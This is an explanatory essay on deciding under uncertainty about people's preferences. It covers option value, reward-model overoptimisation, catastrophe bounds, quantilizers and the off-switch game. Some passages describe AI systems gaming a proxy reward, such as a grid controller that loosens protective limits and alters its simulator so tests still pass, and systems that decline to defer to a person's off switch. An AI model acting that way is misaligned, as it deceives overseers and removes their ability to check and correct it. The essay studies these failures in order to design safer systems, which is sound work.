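The threshold compares acting now with never acting. When a system can wait and learn more, passing the threshold is not enough.

In the example with hypotheses A and B, suppose wrongly accepting the posting would lose 50 points instead of 200. The threshold is then 83%, so the assistant's 88% confidence in A is enough to accept. Accepting now gains 0.884 × 10 − 0.116 × 50 = 3.0 points on average. If the assistant could first make a decisive observation, one that settles which hypothesis is true, it would accept only under A and gain an average of 0.884 × 10 = 8.8 points, minus any loss from the delay. The difference of 5.8 points is the loss it expects to avoid.

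Economists call this difference the quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. A landowner can develop a tract of land now or later, cannot undo the development, and will know its benefits by the second period. The quasi-option value is

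average of the best choice after learning − best average without learning

The value of learning before choosing is never negative, because someone who learns first can still make the choice they would have made otherwise. Nor does it depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" ignored this value and replaced uncertain future benefits with their average.

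The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, whereas one who promises now to keep the forest forever gets 320 or 60.

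Suppose a delay costs d points and the assistant can expect a decisive observation. Acting now is then better than waiting only if the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is smaller than d, which means

p > 1 − d/L

With L = 50 and d = 1, the required probability rises from 83% to 98%, which raises the evidence needed from four working evenings to ten. The less harm waiting does, the surer the assistant should be before it gives up the chance to learn.

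How much this matters in practice varies. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing immediately instead of learning for another year was over 75% of the average amount they would pay. The survey was small, but it suggests people value the chance to find out what they want.

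Financial economists use a related concept, the value of an option to postpone an investment. Fisher argued that it is equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) separates them. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, while the financial version is the net value of waiting. In the example, if waiting loses 1 point, these values are 5.8 and 4.8 points. If waiting lost 7 points, learning would still be worth 5.8 points to someone who waited, but the assistant should accept immediately.

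A posting is the simplest case because it is all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* considers decision makers who can choose how much to commit. It finds that the prospect of learning favours committing less at first more widely than economists had recognised, but not for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

The figure of 8.8 is an expected value, so an AI system that maximises expected value will wait when it should if it includes its later choices in the calculation. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, takes quasi-option value as evidence that systems which maximise expected value will commit too early to irreversible actions, but this is true of a system that ignores its later choices.

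### When more information is worth having

The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result in 1967. On average, making a free observation and then choosing is at least as good as choosing immediately. In the form that Torsell gives, the proof rests on one inequality:

sum over results of (best action for each result) ≥ best single action for the sum of all results

On the left, the chooser can pick a different action for each result. On the right, they have to pick one for every result.

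Even free information has value only if some possible result would change the decision, as Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*. Suppose the assistant, still considering only A and B, can watch one more evening before it declines the invitations. If the owner stays home, the probability of A falls to 65%, which is still above the 50% threshold, so watching has no value. For the posting with a possible loss of 50, the same result would take A below the 83% threshold and lead the assistant to refuse, so watching first raises the value of that decision from 3.0 points to 4.5.

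The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the observation not affect what it measures or the options that remain. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, tells Abbott he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. An assistant that asked the employer about a posting, to see whether the terms would suit its owner, might likewise start a process that the owner could not easily stop.

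The theorem also measures value by the chooser's own probabilities, and when those are wrong, more evidence can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a mistake about the posting would lose 200 points, and the assistant has never considered a deadline (hypothesis C). At a probability of 88% for A, it correctly refuses. After three more working evenings, its probability rises to 96% and it accepts, expecting to gain 2 points. With C included, the probability of A is 65%, and accepting loses 64 points on average.

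### Thinking again about what one wants

People may also be unsure about their own values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart to Good's theorem for this kind of uncertainty. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and are about to fight over it. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have everything they care about.

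Suppose the assistant's owner values "accept the posting" at 3 points. On reflection, they realise that this could mean two years abroad with the family, worth 8 points, or a permanent move alone, worth −2. If they thought accepting was equally likely to lead to either, 3 was the right average. Now that they have distinguished the two, they can accept the first and decline the second. The better of two options is worth at least as much as their average, and more if they differ in value. London and Mohseni use this to prove that reflection has positive expected value, provided that reflecting has no downside of its own, that people's current valuation matches the average they expect to reach after reflecting, and that they think the options they distinguish might differ in value.

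Reflection adds value only if the owner was not already certain to get the better version. If they would have insisted on taking the family anyway, the posting was worth 8 points before they reflected. The theorem also covers only people who work out in more detail what they already care about, not people whose values an experience transforms.

Reflection can also reduce how much evidence a system needs. London and Mohseni show that it may reveal an option that is better by every value the person holds, though they don't guarantee that it will. If a two-year posting near the children's grandparents is better for both career and family than staying, the system doesn't have to know which matters more to the person.

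### Belt buckles and drugs

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) points out that no evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. "How sure we need to be", Rudner wrote, depends on "how serious a mistake would be." We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He wondered what probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had been willing to accept when they tested the first atomic bomb.

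The threshold formula expresses the same idea in numbers. Courts also apply this idea when they require stronger proof to end a patient's treatment than to settle a debt.

One reply is that scientists can report probabilities and leave others to decide what to do. This is partly good advice for a value-learning system. The assistant should store an 88% probability that the person puts their career first, rather than just "career first", because 88% is enough for declining invitations but not for accepting a posting. A system that stored only the conclusion would have to apply the same standard of evidence to every later action.

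Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. This describes the assistant's situation well. To reach 88%, someone had to accept that there were only two hypotheses, that the evenings were independent and that the rates of 90% and 60% were right. A designer might reasonably make these assumptions for an assistant that only declines invitations. If the assistant could also accept a posting, leaving out hypothesis C would be a much more serious mistake.

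### The weight of evidence

Keynes separated the probability of a claim from what he called its weight. Probability depends on the balance of evidence for and against the claim, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes that Keynes relied on this distinction in his later economics, where he wrote that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

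He illustrated the idea with two urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other has them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a white ball is 50% for both, but the figure for the first urn has more weight.

Keynes wasn't sure that weight had much practical importance. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, people should prefer an action whose results they know more about, but he found no principle for calculating how much this should matter. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, notes that philosophers still have no accepted measure of weight.

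A serious objection to using weight at all is that a correct posterior already accounts for all the uncertainty. If someone has to bet immediately on a single draw, and the probability is 50% for either urn, it shouldn't matter which urn the ball comes from.

That is right when the bet must be made now, but weight can show whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a bet on white wins or loses one point, and the bettor may first draw a ball, look at it and put it back. For the first urn, the bet is still worth zero. For the second, if every proportion was equally likely, drawing a white ball raises the chance that the next is white from 50% to 67%. The bettor can then bet after seeing white and decline after seeing black, which is worth a sixth of a point on average. A Bayesian can calculate this without mentioning weight, so its role in the decision is only as a reminder that two equal probabilities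 can differ in how much further evidence would change them.

The objection also depends on the posterior being correct, and the assistant may not know how seriously to take the deadline. After five evenings, the probability of A is 61% with hypothesis C and 88% without it. After eight, the figures are 65% and 96%. Peden defends a measure on which a wider range of probabilities indicates less weight. By that measure, the three extra evenings reduced the weight of the evidence, because the probability of A now depends even more on an assumption that counting evenings cannot test. Keynes would have said that the extra evenings added weight, since they are relevant to B. The range is more useful for deciding about the posting, because it shows that the assistant should look for a deadline instead of counting more evenings.

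### When doing nothing cannot be undone

Inaction can be irreversible too, so the risk of irreversible harm does not always favour waiting. On climate change, the OECD points out that money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but that the climate may be permanently damaged if governments wait for better science.

The threshold formula does not automatically favour inaction, because G includes whatever the person loses if the system does nothing. Suppose the assistant notices signs that its owner has collapsed. Calling an ambulance unnecessarily does 1 point of harm, and failing to call one when it is needed does 200. The threshold is 1/201, so a 0.5% probability that the owner needs an ambulance is enough to justify calling. Irreversibility lowers the evidence needed here because the irreversible harm comes from not acting.

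A job offer that expires tonight, while the owner is on a flight and out of reach, combines both problems. Waiting means refusing, so the assistant has no chance to learn first and the simple threshold applies again. With A at 88%, the assistant should accept if the possible loss is 50 and refuse if it is 200. If the offer were worth 100 points instead of 10, the threshold for a loss of 200 would fall to 67% and the assistant should accept. But the 88% assumes that A and B are the only explanations. Including the deadline as a third explanation puts A at 61%, and the assistant should then refuse even the 100-point offer if the possible loss is 200.

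### Standards that nothing can meet

A system could also demand so much evidence that it never acts. Suppose it always reserves 5% probability for explanations nobody has thought of, and assumes that the posting would be a mistake under all of them. Its confidence that accepting is right can then never exceed 95%, so no record could justify accepting a posting that needs 95.2%. More varied evidence gives the designer a reason to reduce that reserve, because an unknown explanation would have to fit behaviour in many different situations.

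Too much caution also causes losses. Suppose the offer expires tonight, the possible loss is 50 points, and A and B are the only explanations. Accepting at 88% confidence then gains 3 points on average, which a system that required 95% would give up by refusing. Over a hundred such offers, that system would avoid about 12 bad postings and miss about 88 good ones, for a net loss of around 300 points.

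Keynes saw that people must eventually stop collecting evidence and act, but found "no evident principle" for deciding when. London and Mohseni prove a stopping rule for reflection on values. If each round of reflection has a fixed cost and brings less benefit than the last, a person should stop once the expected benefit of the next round is less than its cost. This answers the worry that a system that can always reflect further will never act.

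Evidence about other people's preferences may not meet the condition that benefits keep shrinking. In the posting example with a possible loss of 200, the assistant is at 88% and needs 95.2%. Watching one more evening is worth nothing on its own, because even if the owner works, the probability rises only to 92%. Watching two is also worth nothing, because two working evenings raise it only to 94.5%. Three working evenings would take it past the threshold, and the chance of this makes watching all three worth 1.4 points. If each evening watched takes 0.2 points off the total, a system that considers only the next evening will stop immediately, whereas one that plans three evenings ahead will continue and gain 0.8 points on average.

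## How hard a system may optimise on limited preference data

The thresholds for declining invitations or accepting a posting apply to one action the assistant is already considering. A system that searches many actions for the one with the highest estimated reward needs better evidence, because the actions it overrates are the most likely to be chosen.

### Why a harder search makes errors worse

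Suppose the assistant generates plans for its owner's week and picks the one with the highest proxy reward. The true rewards of ordinary plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy measures them perfectly. But one plan in a thousand cancels a hospital appointment. The proxy gives such a plan 10 points for the free time, while its true reward is −20.

| Plans considered | Average proxy reward of the chosen plan | Average true reward |
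|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −11.5 |

The proxy is right about 99.9% of plans, which is good enough for choosing among ten plans. Among a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one cancels the appointment, and if so the system will choose such a plan. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so the system gets no sign that anything is wrong.

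Researchers use the term overoptimisation for the point past which more effort to raise the proxy reward lowers the true one. Ordinary noise in the proxy is less harmful. If the errors follow a bell curve as wide as that of the true rewards and are unrelated to them, the true reward keeps rising, but only half as fast as the proxy reward. The true reward falls only if the errors grow as the search moves away from familiar cases. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give its highest score to an answer that is far too long.

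### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the large one, then optimised language models against the smaller models.

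They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the system's behaviour and its starting behaviour. One method, best-of-n, draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true reward followed two formulas:

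best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about seven times the divergence at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

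Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't. They also calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during optimisation should delay the point at which further optimisation makes results worse, if the constants in their formula stay the same each time.

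Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward during training, based on how far the model has diverged from the original. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because it didn't improve the true reward at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another.

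### A divergence budget for a given number of comparisons

A divergence budget is a cap on how far an optimised system may depart from a reference behaviour. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how large the budget should be for a given amount of preference data. They proved that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The gain is the average true reward of the system's choices minus that of the reference behaviour, which takes no account of reward. The other symbols are:

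- σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers
- K, the divergence budget
- M, the number of comparisons
- p, the share of all possible answers that suit a given request, which represents how far comparisons made for one request help with another

The "min" means that the smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and each term comes from a separate half of the proof.

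The part of the argument about divergence relies on the reference behaviour ignoring reward, so that the rewards of its choices follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality, changing the behaviour by a divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This limit is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The half about data follows from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the request. Because the model treats the values of answers as independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, and the system can expect only an average reward from it. The system's gain therefore cannot exceed that of the best of about 2pM random draws from the bell curve, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit would hold even if the comparisons revealed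 the exact value of every answer in them.

With p = 1, the formula gives these limits:

| Comparisons | Largest useful budget K | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4σ |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 21%. The budget should grow with the logarithm of M, so a hundred times the data supports only 4.6 more units of divergence. Irrelevant data don't count, so a million comparisons with p = 0.01 are worth the same as 10,000 with p = 1. With only five comparisons, all relevant, the ceiling stops rising at a budget of 2.4, which best-of-n reaches with about 29 candidate plans.

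The theorem gives a ceiling but does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the ceiling. Their proxy gives each answer its average value given the data, so it scores unfamiliar answers as average and further optimisation does no harm. Real reward models can score unfamiliar answers confidently but wrongly, and a divergence budget is a way to keep the system away from such answers. Zhu and colleagues suggested using such a budget as a rough substitute for their pessimistic estimator.

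To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. They then applied best-of-n, with up to 8,192 answers per request, to 128 requests not used in training. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward reached, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results were similar when random mistakes changed about a third of the judge's choices.

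This is strong evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly, but it doesn't clearly favour √(log M) over log M. The judge was a program, and its preferences may be easier to learn than people's. The researchers found each peak from the judge's scores, but a developer who has only the comparisons cannot see where the true reward starts to fall.

### When a small divergence is enough to do harm

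A divergence budget works badly when a few errors are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the proxy reward into the true reward plus an error, and asked how often the error takes extreme values. Extreme values quickly become vanishingly rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, but stay common enough in a heavy-tailed one to dominate the average.

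Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t points is 1/t². An error above a million points then occurs once in a trillion answers. A system that produces such an answer once in every 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by at least 10 points with a divergence of only 0.00015. If the proxy rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.017 points.

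Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a system can reach any proxy reward under any limit on divergence without improving the true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no maximum, then loosening the penalty on divergence improves the true reward without limit. The first result shows that such high-scoring behaviour exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

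Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary generated text looked close to a bell curve, and a search for high-scoring nonsense found only sequences that the original language model was extremely unlikely to write. Using the best of them in 1% of answers would take a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are unrelated to the true reward in practice, and they warn that future reward signals could be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are.

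### How much information a safe goal needs

Averages do not show whether a bad result is merely disappointing or a disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe by comparing two robots. One is untrained, knows nothing about its surroundings or what people want, and will probably fall over and lie there. The other is supremely capable but pursues a goal unrelated to human wishes, and could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper places a safety threshold between the average values of these two results and calls performance below it catastrophic.

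One example is a program that runs an electricity grid. If it does nothing, people carry on managing the grid. If it acts at random, nobody will accept its changes to the software. If it is highly competent and its goal is to have few outages and pass simulated safety tests, it may loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward function that the proxy must contain for a fully capable system to stay above the threshold:

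bits ≥ (1/A) × [v × log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here v is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. The uninformed value u is the average value a capable system achieves with a goal unrelated to human wishes, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The attainability A is a capable system's highest chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

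With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 2.33 bits. If every outcome is worth either 0 or 1, that is roughly the information needed to raise the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 50%. With an attainability of one in a million, the system might face any of a million environments, each with its own attainable outcomes. Knowing which outcomes are good in one environment doesn't help identify the good ones in another, so the proxy needs 2.33 bits for each environment, or about 2.3 million bits in total.

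One comparison provides at most one bit of information, so the developers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons if they had no other source. That is ten times as many as in Community Alignment, the largest of the three preference datasets described earlier. But 2.3 million bits is only 290 kilobytes, about the text of a short book, and language models learn from vastly more text than that. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far larger. For a program that manages a company's software, they suggest a terabyte for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

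More capable systems need more information because they optimise the proxy to its extreme. A system that can barely affect the world is safe even if its goal contains no information, whereas the theorem applies to one that knows its environment and finds the best possible way to raise its proxy reward. The attainability term has the opposite effect, because a system that can bring about a chosen outcome more reliably needs fewer alternatives, which lowers the bound.

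The researchers also proved that limited optimisation can be useful with very little information. For any number of bits above zero, some proxy and some level of optimisation give a better result than acting with no information, as long as the best uninformed ways of behaving are not all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so a developer can't use it to decide how far to optimise the proxy they already have.

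### What generalisation changes

The figure of 2.3 million bits depends mainly on the assumption that outcomes are valued independently, so that learning the value of one gives no information about the others. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who hates losing power on Monday will also hate losing it on Tuesday. If the true reward were a weighted sum of ten known features, storing each weight to about one part in a million would take 20 bits, so the whole function would take 200 bits regardless of the number of outcomes.

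Marklund and colleagues consider a limited form of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same value, but the values of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but A is now the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome. Suppose each group contains a thousand outcomes, each with an attainability of one in a million. If no two outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environment, the system can reach the group one time in a thousand, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits. If all thousand are attainable in the same environments, grouping them does not change the bound.

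The researchers think the second case is closer to the truth, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same circumstances. This is plausible for outcomes that are physically alike, but people also place similar value on outcomes that look very different. A family that cannot have dinner together on Wednesday may be just as happy with lunch on Saturday. A proxy that captures such substitutes needs much less information than the independent case suggests.

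The same objection weakens the terabyte estimate. The theorem counts the bits needed to find a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it. Safe outcomes may be extremely rare among all conceivable records of a company's software, but mostly because nearly all such records would be gibberish. A system that can recognise gibberish can rule those out without any data on human preferences.

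If a reward model could generalise from a handful of comparisons to the whole reward function, the term with M, the number of comparisons, would drop out of the ceiling on the gain, leaving only the divergence budget as a limit. The experiments suggest that real reward models are far from generalising this well. The models tested could succeed on new requests only by generalising, yet their gains still grew roughly as slowly as the formula predicts.

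So the information bound is more useful as a warning about features missing from the proxy than as an estimate of how much data a system needs. 200 bits are enough if the ten features are the right ones, but more precise weights will not protect something people care about if the list omits it.

### Measuring a catastrophe from what people already have

The same researchers have since replaced their definition. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call the earlier version "problematic" because it depends on what a capable system with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is hard to know. The new version uses two other reference points:

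- The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the system. It is also a natural reference point for penalising a system's side effects.
- The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. To make this precise, the researchers use whichever unrelated random process has the shortest computer program.

In the game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that a player has spent months building and will keep improving. The orthogonal value might be the value of a world made of random blocks. That world would have no city, but it would also be very unlikely to contain anything the player detests, so it is much better than what a malicious system could produce.

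Performance is η-catastrophic (η is the Greek letter eta) if

performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

The number η is the share of existing benefits that the system destroys. In a simple grid example, the baseline is worth 7.8 points and the orthogonal value is 0, so a system that achieves 3.9 points has destroyed half of what people would have had without it.

Regret compares a system with the best possible behaviour, so it cannot show whether the system has helped or harmed the person. Suppose the best behaviour is worth 100 points and the system's is worth 80, so the regret is 20 points. The system has helped the person if they would have had 60 points without it, but harmed them if they would have had 90.

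The definition handles irreversible actions poorly because it uses average performance. A system with a 1% chance of destroying everything and a 99% chance of changing nothing is only 0.01-catastrophic. The earlier theorem is still mathematically correct, but whether falling below its threshold counts as a catastrophe under the new definition depends on how the old and new reference values compare.

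### A proxy that is right three times out of four

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how a proxy can pass a demanding test and still lead to the worst outcome. In its example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. A turn slows a train down, and if both turn, they crash.

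| Setting | Value to people | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three settings out of four, but a system that maximises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a test that tolerated errors on one setting in a million would still accept a proxy that causes a crash when maximised. Cross and colleagues proved that the only safe test of this kind tolerates no errors, unless people regard some settings as perfect.

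A system that accounts for every feature people care about can also fail if it weights them wrongly. In another of their examples, an AI system runs a restaurant and correctly values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it puts too much weight on the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe one of their constructions as unnatural. But an error can do damage even if it doesn't fall on the worst setting. If a single error puts a randomly chosen setting at the top of the ranking, a maximising system will choose it. In the railway example, this would give an average value of 0.5 instead of 0.9, even though the proxy is right about every other setting.

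### Choosing at random from the best

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that trades shares for profit regardless of whether it crashes the market.

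A quantilizer chooses only from the top fraction q of actions, where the size of that fraction is measured by how often a reference behaviour chooses each action. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), if the reference behaviour takes an action in the top fraction with probability P, the quantilizer takes it with probability P/q. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference behaviour, and if no action does negative harm, the average harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference behaviour.

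Suppose human signallers send both trains straight 90% of the time and cause a crash once in 100,000 times. Using the faulty proxy from the table, a quantilizer with q = 10% would give these results:

| Who sets the switches | Both straight | Crash | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers | 90% | 0.001% | 0.87 |
| Quantilizer | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.90 |
| Maximiser | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

The quantilizer does better than the signallers even though its proxy ranks the crash first, but it causes ten times as many crashes as they do. If a crash were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the quantilizer's average would be 0.80, worse than the signallers' 0.86. Choosing from the top half instead of the top tenth would raise its average to 0.88, so a system should optimise less when the possible harm is worse.

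Quantilizers also guard against heavy-tailed errors better than divergence budgets do. The system with a divergence of 0.00015 made a one-in-a-trillion answer ten million times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with q = 10% could make it at most ten times as likely. The protection weakens if a system quantilizes each step separately, because the increases multiply across steps. A harmful sequence of five steps could become 100,000 times as likely. The system should therefore rank and choose whole plans.

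The main objection to limiting optimisation is that it reduces performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the strength of optimisation restricts everything a system does and is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, and that limiting how far ahead a system plans is more promising. The objection is strong when the goal is clear and anyone can check the result, as with a mathematical proof. It is weaker when the system has learned its goal from a small number of comparisons, because beyond a certain amount of optimisation those comparisons cannot support any further gain.

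Choosing the reference behaviour is a harder problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. Signallers have set the same switches thousands of times, but the assistant's owner may never have had a job offer from abroad. The assistant could use other people's decisions instead, but if 30% of people accept such offers and the proxy ranks accepting first, a quantilizer with q = 10% will accept every time. Quantilizers make a system unlikely to do something almost nobody does, but they offer little protection against a common choice that is wrong for this owner.

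## Acting narrowly, asking and deferring

If the owner's record and other people's decisions don't show whether a job abroad would suit the owner, the assistant can still ask, or take a smaller step that the owner can reverse. Researchers have proposed several rules for when a system should do this. Many make the system cautious when its confidence is low, which fails if it is confident for bad reasons. A few instead make it cautious when there are gaps in the evidence.

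### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a system that serves a person would let that person stop it. The system is considering an action worth U points to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for 0 points, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

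Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A program can book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 points to her, with every value equally likely, so booking immediately is worth 10 points on average. If the program asks first, Alice approves with 60% probability, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 points on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 points on average.

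In general, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of two numbers:

P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0

P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0

For the hotel these are 18 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so waiting is 8 points better than the next best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the advantage of waiting is never negative if the person always chooses what is better for them, and that it is above zero whenever U might be either positive or negative. The person's answer is free information, as in Good's theorem.

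The advantage of asking shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If the program's estimate ranges from −10 to 90 points, booking immediately is worth 40 points and asking is worth 40.5. If asking took up even one point's worth of Alice's attention, the program would do better to book immediately.

That is sensible when the confidence is justified. Suppose the calendar assistant has seen its owner work twelve evenings in a row and is deciding whether to accept a posting. Accepting gains 10 points if the owner puts career first (hypothesis A) and loses 50 if career and family matter equally (hypothesis B). If the assistant considers only these two hypotheses, it is 99% sure of A, and asking the owner first is worth only 0.4 points. If it also considers that the deadline might explain the evenings (hypothesis C), the probability of A falls to 66%, and asking is 17 points better than accepting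 immediately. An assistant that has overlooked the deadline therefore has almost no incentive to ask, even though it badly needs to.

The result also depends on the person choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A system that is certain what a person wants will wait only if that person never chooses wrongly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the system's choice depends on five statistics.

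### When a system will not wait

Neth gives two reasons why uncertainty about a person's wishes may not be enough to make a system defer. First, the system may not value learning. Good's theorem on the value of learning covers systems that maximise expected value and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A designer may prefer a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such a system can do better by its own standards if it avoids information that might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also too slow for many realistic problems, so a well-informed system would not be certain of updating correctly.

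Second, the answer may be misleading. Alice might lie, deceive herself, or say yes and have the program hear no. Suppose her answer is the opposite of what she wants with probability ε. In the second hotel example, asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40, the value of booking immediately, once ε exceeds 1.2%. At 2%, a refusal lowers the probability that Alice wants the hotel from 90% to 16%, but booking would still have a positive expected value, because a 16% chance of gaining 45 points outweighs an 84% chance of losing 5. Real answers can be much less reliable than this, as the repeated choices between kidney patients showed.

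When the possible loss is larger, waiting for the owner's answer is worthwhile even if that answer is much less reliable. Suppose the posting could lose 200 points and the assistant is 96% sure of A. Asking is then better than accepting as long as the owner's answer is wrong less than 45% of the time. The danger is greatest when a system wrongly concludes that little is at stake. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. A system confident that people wouldn't mind might go ahead without asking, and one such mistake would be enough to do permanent damage.

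Neth accepts that a program with sensible starting beliefs may be right to ignore Alice. But the off-switch game was meant to make systems safe without anyone having to specify people's values correctly, and specifying the starting beliefs correctly is presumably just as hard.

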